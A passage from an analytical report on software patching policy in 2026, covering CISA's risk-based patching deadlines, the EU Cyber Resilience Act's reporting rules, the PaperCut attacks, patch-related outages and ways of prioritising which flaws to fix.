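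Real attacks would differ from this example. Abbasi counts from the day CISA lists a flaw, though Verizon's text describes the first week as starting at detection. By the day of listing, somebody is already exploiting the flaw, and the fix may have been out for a while. Owners also tend to prioritise exposed equipment. In Verizon's 2024 data, they fully fixed 54% of listed flaws in network-edge equipment, compared with 38% of all listed flaws, so attackers might find fewer of the easiest targets open. But organisations that use scanning tools may patch faster than those that don't, which would leave more servers open across the internet than in the example.

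### CISA's new deadlines

Since 2021, US civilian agencies have had binding deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The security firm Tenable says the old rule allowed 14 days for most newer flaws, regardless of the risk to a particular system. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek.

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced that rule. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, gives attackers' use of AI as one reason for the change, because it "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack. The deadline now depends on four questions:

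- Can outsiders reach the system over a public network?
- Has CISA listed the flaw as exploited?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the system?

Each agency answers the first question for its own systems, and CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE record. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers. The table below condenses them.

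| Number of "yes" answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the flaw is neither listed nor on an exposed system |
| One | 14 days if the flaw is listed, 60 if the system is exposed or the attack can be automated, otherwise the next major upgrade |
| None | The next major upgrade |

If a listed flaw has a three-day deadline and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether anyone has already broken in, because patching does not remove an attacker who got in earlier.

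Most organisations in Verizon's data take far longer than three days to fix flaws, but the three-day deadline applies to few of them. According to Tenable, when CISA analysed one large agency, only 1% of the flaws on its machines fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The agency could therefore fix the most dangerous flaws sooner without patching everything faster.

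Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that agencies have 180 days, until 7 December, to meet the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules. Other organisations don't have to follow the directive, though CISA encourages them to.

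The 2026 attacks on PaperCut show why a flaw should be able to get a three-day deadline before CISA lists it. The flaws gave attackers control of servers, the servers were on the internet, and criminals could automate the attack. Under the new rule, these three conditions would have given an organisation until 30 August to install the first patch, or until the morning of 31 August to install the second. The AI-assisted operator broke into the first victim on the evening of 31 August. CISA listed the flaws that same day, so a three-day deadline counted from the listing would have ended on 3 September, after the last recorded break-in. A deadline would not have helped customers whose version had no patch.

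### Reporting under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates makers of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Most of the Act's other duties, including the duty to fix flaws "without delay", begin on 11 December 2027.

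The reporting deadlines don't limit how long manufacturers can take to release a fix or customers can take to install it. They also don't apply to flaws that nobody has exploited, so a company that uses AI to find hundreds of unexploited flaws doesn't have to report them. If attackers start exploiting many of those flaws, the number of reports will rise.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that the rules for 2027 are already out of date. A manufacturer must show that its product has no known exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, and must repeat the assessment only after a substantial change. An AI agent could find a serious flaw the following week for around $100 per attempt. The certificate would then describe a vulnerable product as secure, and the manufacturer would not have to repeat the assessment because it had not changed the product.

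He is right that a certificate can quickly go out of date, and AI probably makes this happen more often, given how many old, severe bugs came to light in 2026. But certified products could contain undiscovered flaws long before AI, and after the first assessment, the Act still requires manufacturers to handle flaws and supply security updates throughout a product's support period.

Mayoral-Vilches also expects automated attacks to become so common that "active exploitation" stops being a useful trigger for reports. That had not happened by late 2026, when Google knew of attacks on only a tiny share of the year's disclosed flaws. The PHP flaws show how the trigger could become hard to apply. Companies recorded huge numbers of attempts with exploit code that mostly failed, and a manufacturer would have to decide which of them counted as active exploitation.

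His argument that manufacturers can no longer release fixes before attackers strike has the least support. It relies on Zero Day Clock's figures, which depend heavily on how the site counted, whereas Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change. Much of the delay in Verizon's data also comes after the manufacturer has released a fix. A company could release one within a day and still have a third of its customers' machines vulnerable four weeks later.

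Mayoral-Vilches proposes that AI agents should test and defend products continuously. In his trials on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower, the defending agent contained attacks that took over the same robots when they were undefended. His company develops such agents. Comparing defended robots with undefended ones also doesn't show whether an agent works better than installing updates promptly. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences and found the best evidence for established secure design practices. Defences built on language models had been measured the least.

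### Seven days, 30 days and the cost of haste

Amazon's security chief has argued that patching deadlines of 7 and 30 days assume a delay between the fix and the attack that no longer exists. Verizon similarly claims in its press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that AI is shortening the time to attack from months to hours. Several cases from 2026 support these claims, including the PaperCut campaign, which began less than five days after the first patch. But attackers were already this fast with the flaws they most wanted before AI agents could help them.

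In Mosk's data on the Glasswing firms, attackers first used about 42 of the 221 exploited flaws (19%) after the day of publication but within 90 days. These are roughly the flaws a shorter deadline would affect, because the choice between 3, 7, 30 and 90 days could have decided whether the patch came before the first attack. Most of the other flaws were already under attack by publication, too early for any deadline to help. The rest were first attacked after more than 90 days, so a 30-day deadline would normally have been enough.

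This calculation understates the value of patching quickly, because most victims of a popular exploit are attacked after its first victims. An organisation that installs a fix two days after a zero-day becomes public may still avoid attacks by criminals who copy the exploit. But the calculation does show that a 30-day deadline prevents many attacks, though it is too slow for the most dangerous flaws.

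Hurried patching can also cause outages. ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026) reported that a system US National Security Agency employees use to share classified information temporarily went down on 17 November 2026. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and several other sources traced the outage to the patching of flaws in PHP, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The Associated Press also reported Clayton's explanation. An AI-assisted review had prompted the PHP fixes, so the outage was an indirect consequence of using AI to find flaws.

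The outage is weak evidence against short deadlines, however. It came 27 days after the PHP Foundation released its fixes, and CISA's directives don't apply to national security systems. A single failure also can't show how often patches cause outages, since many other organisations installed the same fixes.

Five days later, Clayton said, "We are going to have glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" (quoted in Francis, 2026, *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages*). According to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026), he was talking about modernising ageing computer systems, which includes much more than security patches.

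A patch can also fail to remove a flaw completely. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which this happened with about 7% of 4,080 security fixes. If that rate applied to CISA's catalogue, an organisation with 16 listed flaws, the median Verizon reports, would expect about one incomplete fix. The risk may be higher when a vendor skips tests, as PaperCut did with its emergency patches.

Whether an organisation should test a patch before installing it depends on how the risk of an outage from an untested patch compares with the risk of a break-in during testing. Suppose skipping a week of tests adds a 1% chance of an outage costing £100,000, an expected cost of £1,000. If a break-in would cost £2 million, skipping the tests is worthwhile when a week's delay adds more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of a break-in. These figures are invented, but the chance could easily be higher than that for an exposed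 server under mass attack, and it is probably lower for an internal machine with a flaw that nobody has exploited. CISA's system of several deadlines fits this reasoning better than one short deadline for every flaw.

### When a patch would come too late

Automatic updates remove the delay of waiting for someone to install a fix. Patches for the programs on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of an organisation's machines, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to turn on automatic security updates by default where these suit the product, and to let users opt out.

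Automatic updating can also spread a faulty update before anyone notices the problem. In July 2024 an automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Vendors can reduce this risk by updating a small share of machines first and stopping if those fail, but the remaining machines then wait longer for the fix.

An organisation can also take a system off the public internet, which helps even before a fix exists. CISA allows more time to patch some flaws on systems that aren't exposed. If CISA hasn't listed a flaw, but attackers can automate an attack on it that gives them total control, a federal agency has three days to patch an exposed server and 60 days to patch one reachable only from inside its network. If CISA has listed the flaw, the deadline is three days for both, presumably because an attacker who gets into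 the network some other way could still exploit the flaw. But many systems, such as public websites and remote-access equipment, have to stay reachable from the internet to do their job.

For those systems, a filter can block known attacks until the fix is in place, as a web firewall did for at least one PaperCut target. The organisation still needs to install the patch, because an attacker may be able to change the exploit to get past the filter, and an AI agent could try many variations quickly.

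An organisation with more flaws than it can fix has to judge which ones attackers are most likely to use next. Verizon's analysis with the security firm Empirical Security suggests that recent attacks are a useful guide. CISA's catalogue contained 1,526 flaws in February 2026, and the researchers had detected attacks on 991 of them in the previous 12 months. Nearly half of those 991 were attacked almost every day, and four fifths of that group had CVE records from before 2024. Faster exploit writing adds little to the danger from these older flaws, because attackers have had working exploits for years.

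The researchers then used six years of data on about 1,000 flaws to estimate how likely each one was to be exploited in the next 30 days. The probability fell by about half 30 days after the last attack, then halved again at 90 days and at around nine months, leaving it at about an eighth of its level just after an attack. Verizon therefore suggests that an organisation may do better to fix an unlisted flaw that attackers used recently before a listed one that they seem to have abandoned.

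This approach works partly because attackers can maintain only so many exploits at once, and Verizon warns that AI could change that. Other ways of ranking flaws already have problems. Mayoral-Vilches found that two common scores, one for severity and one for likelihood of exploitation, had become worse at predicting how soon attacks would come. Microsoft's ratings also poorly predicted which Windows flaws Mythos Preview could use to crash the system in the laboratory.
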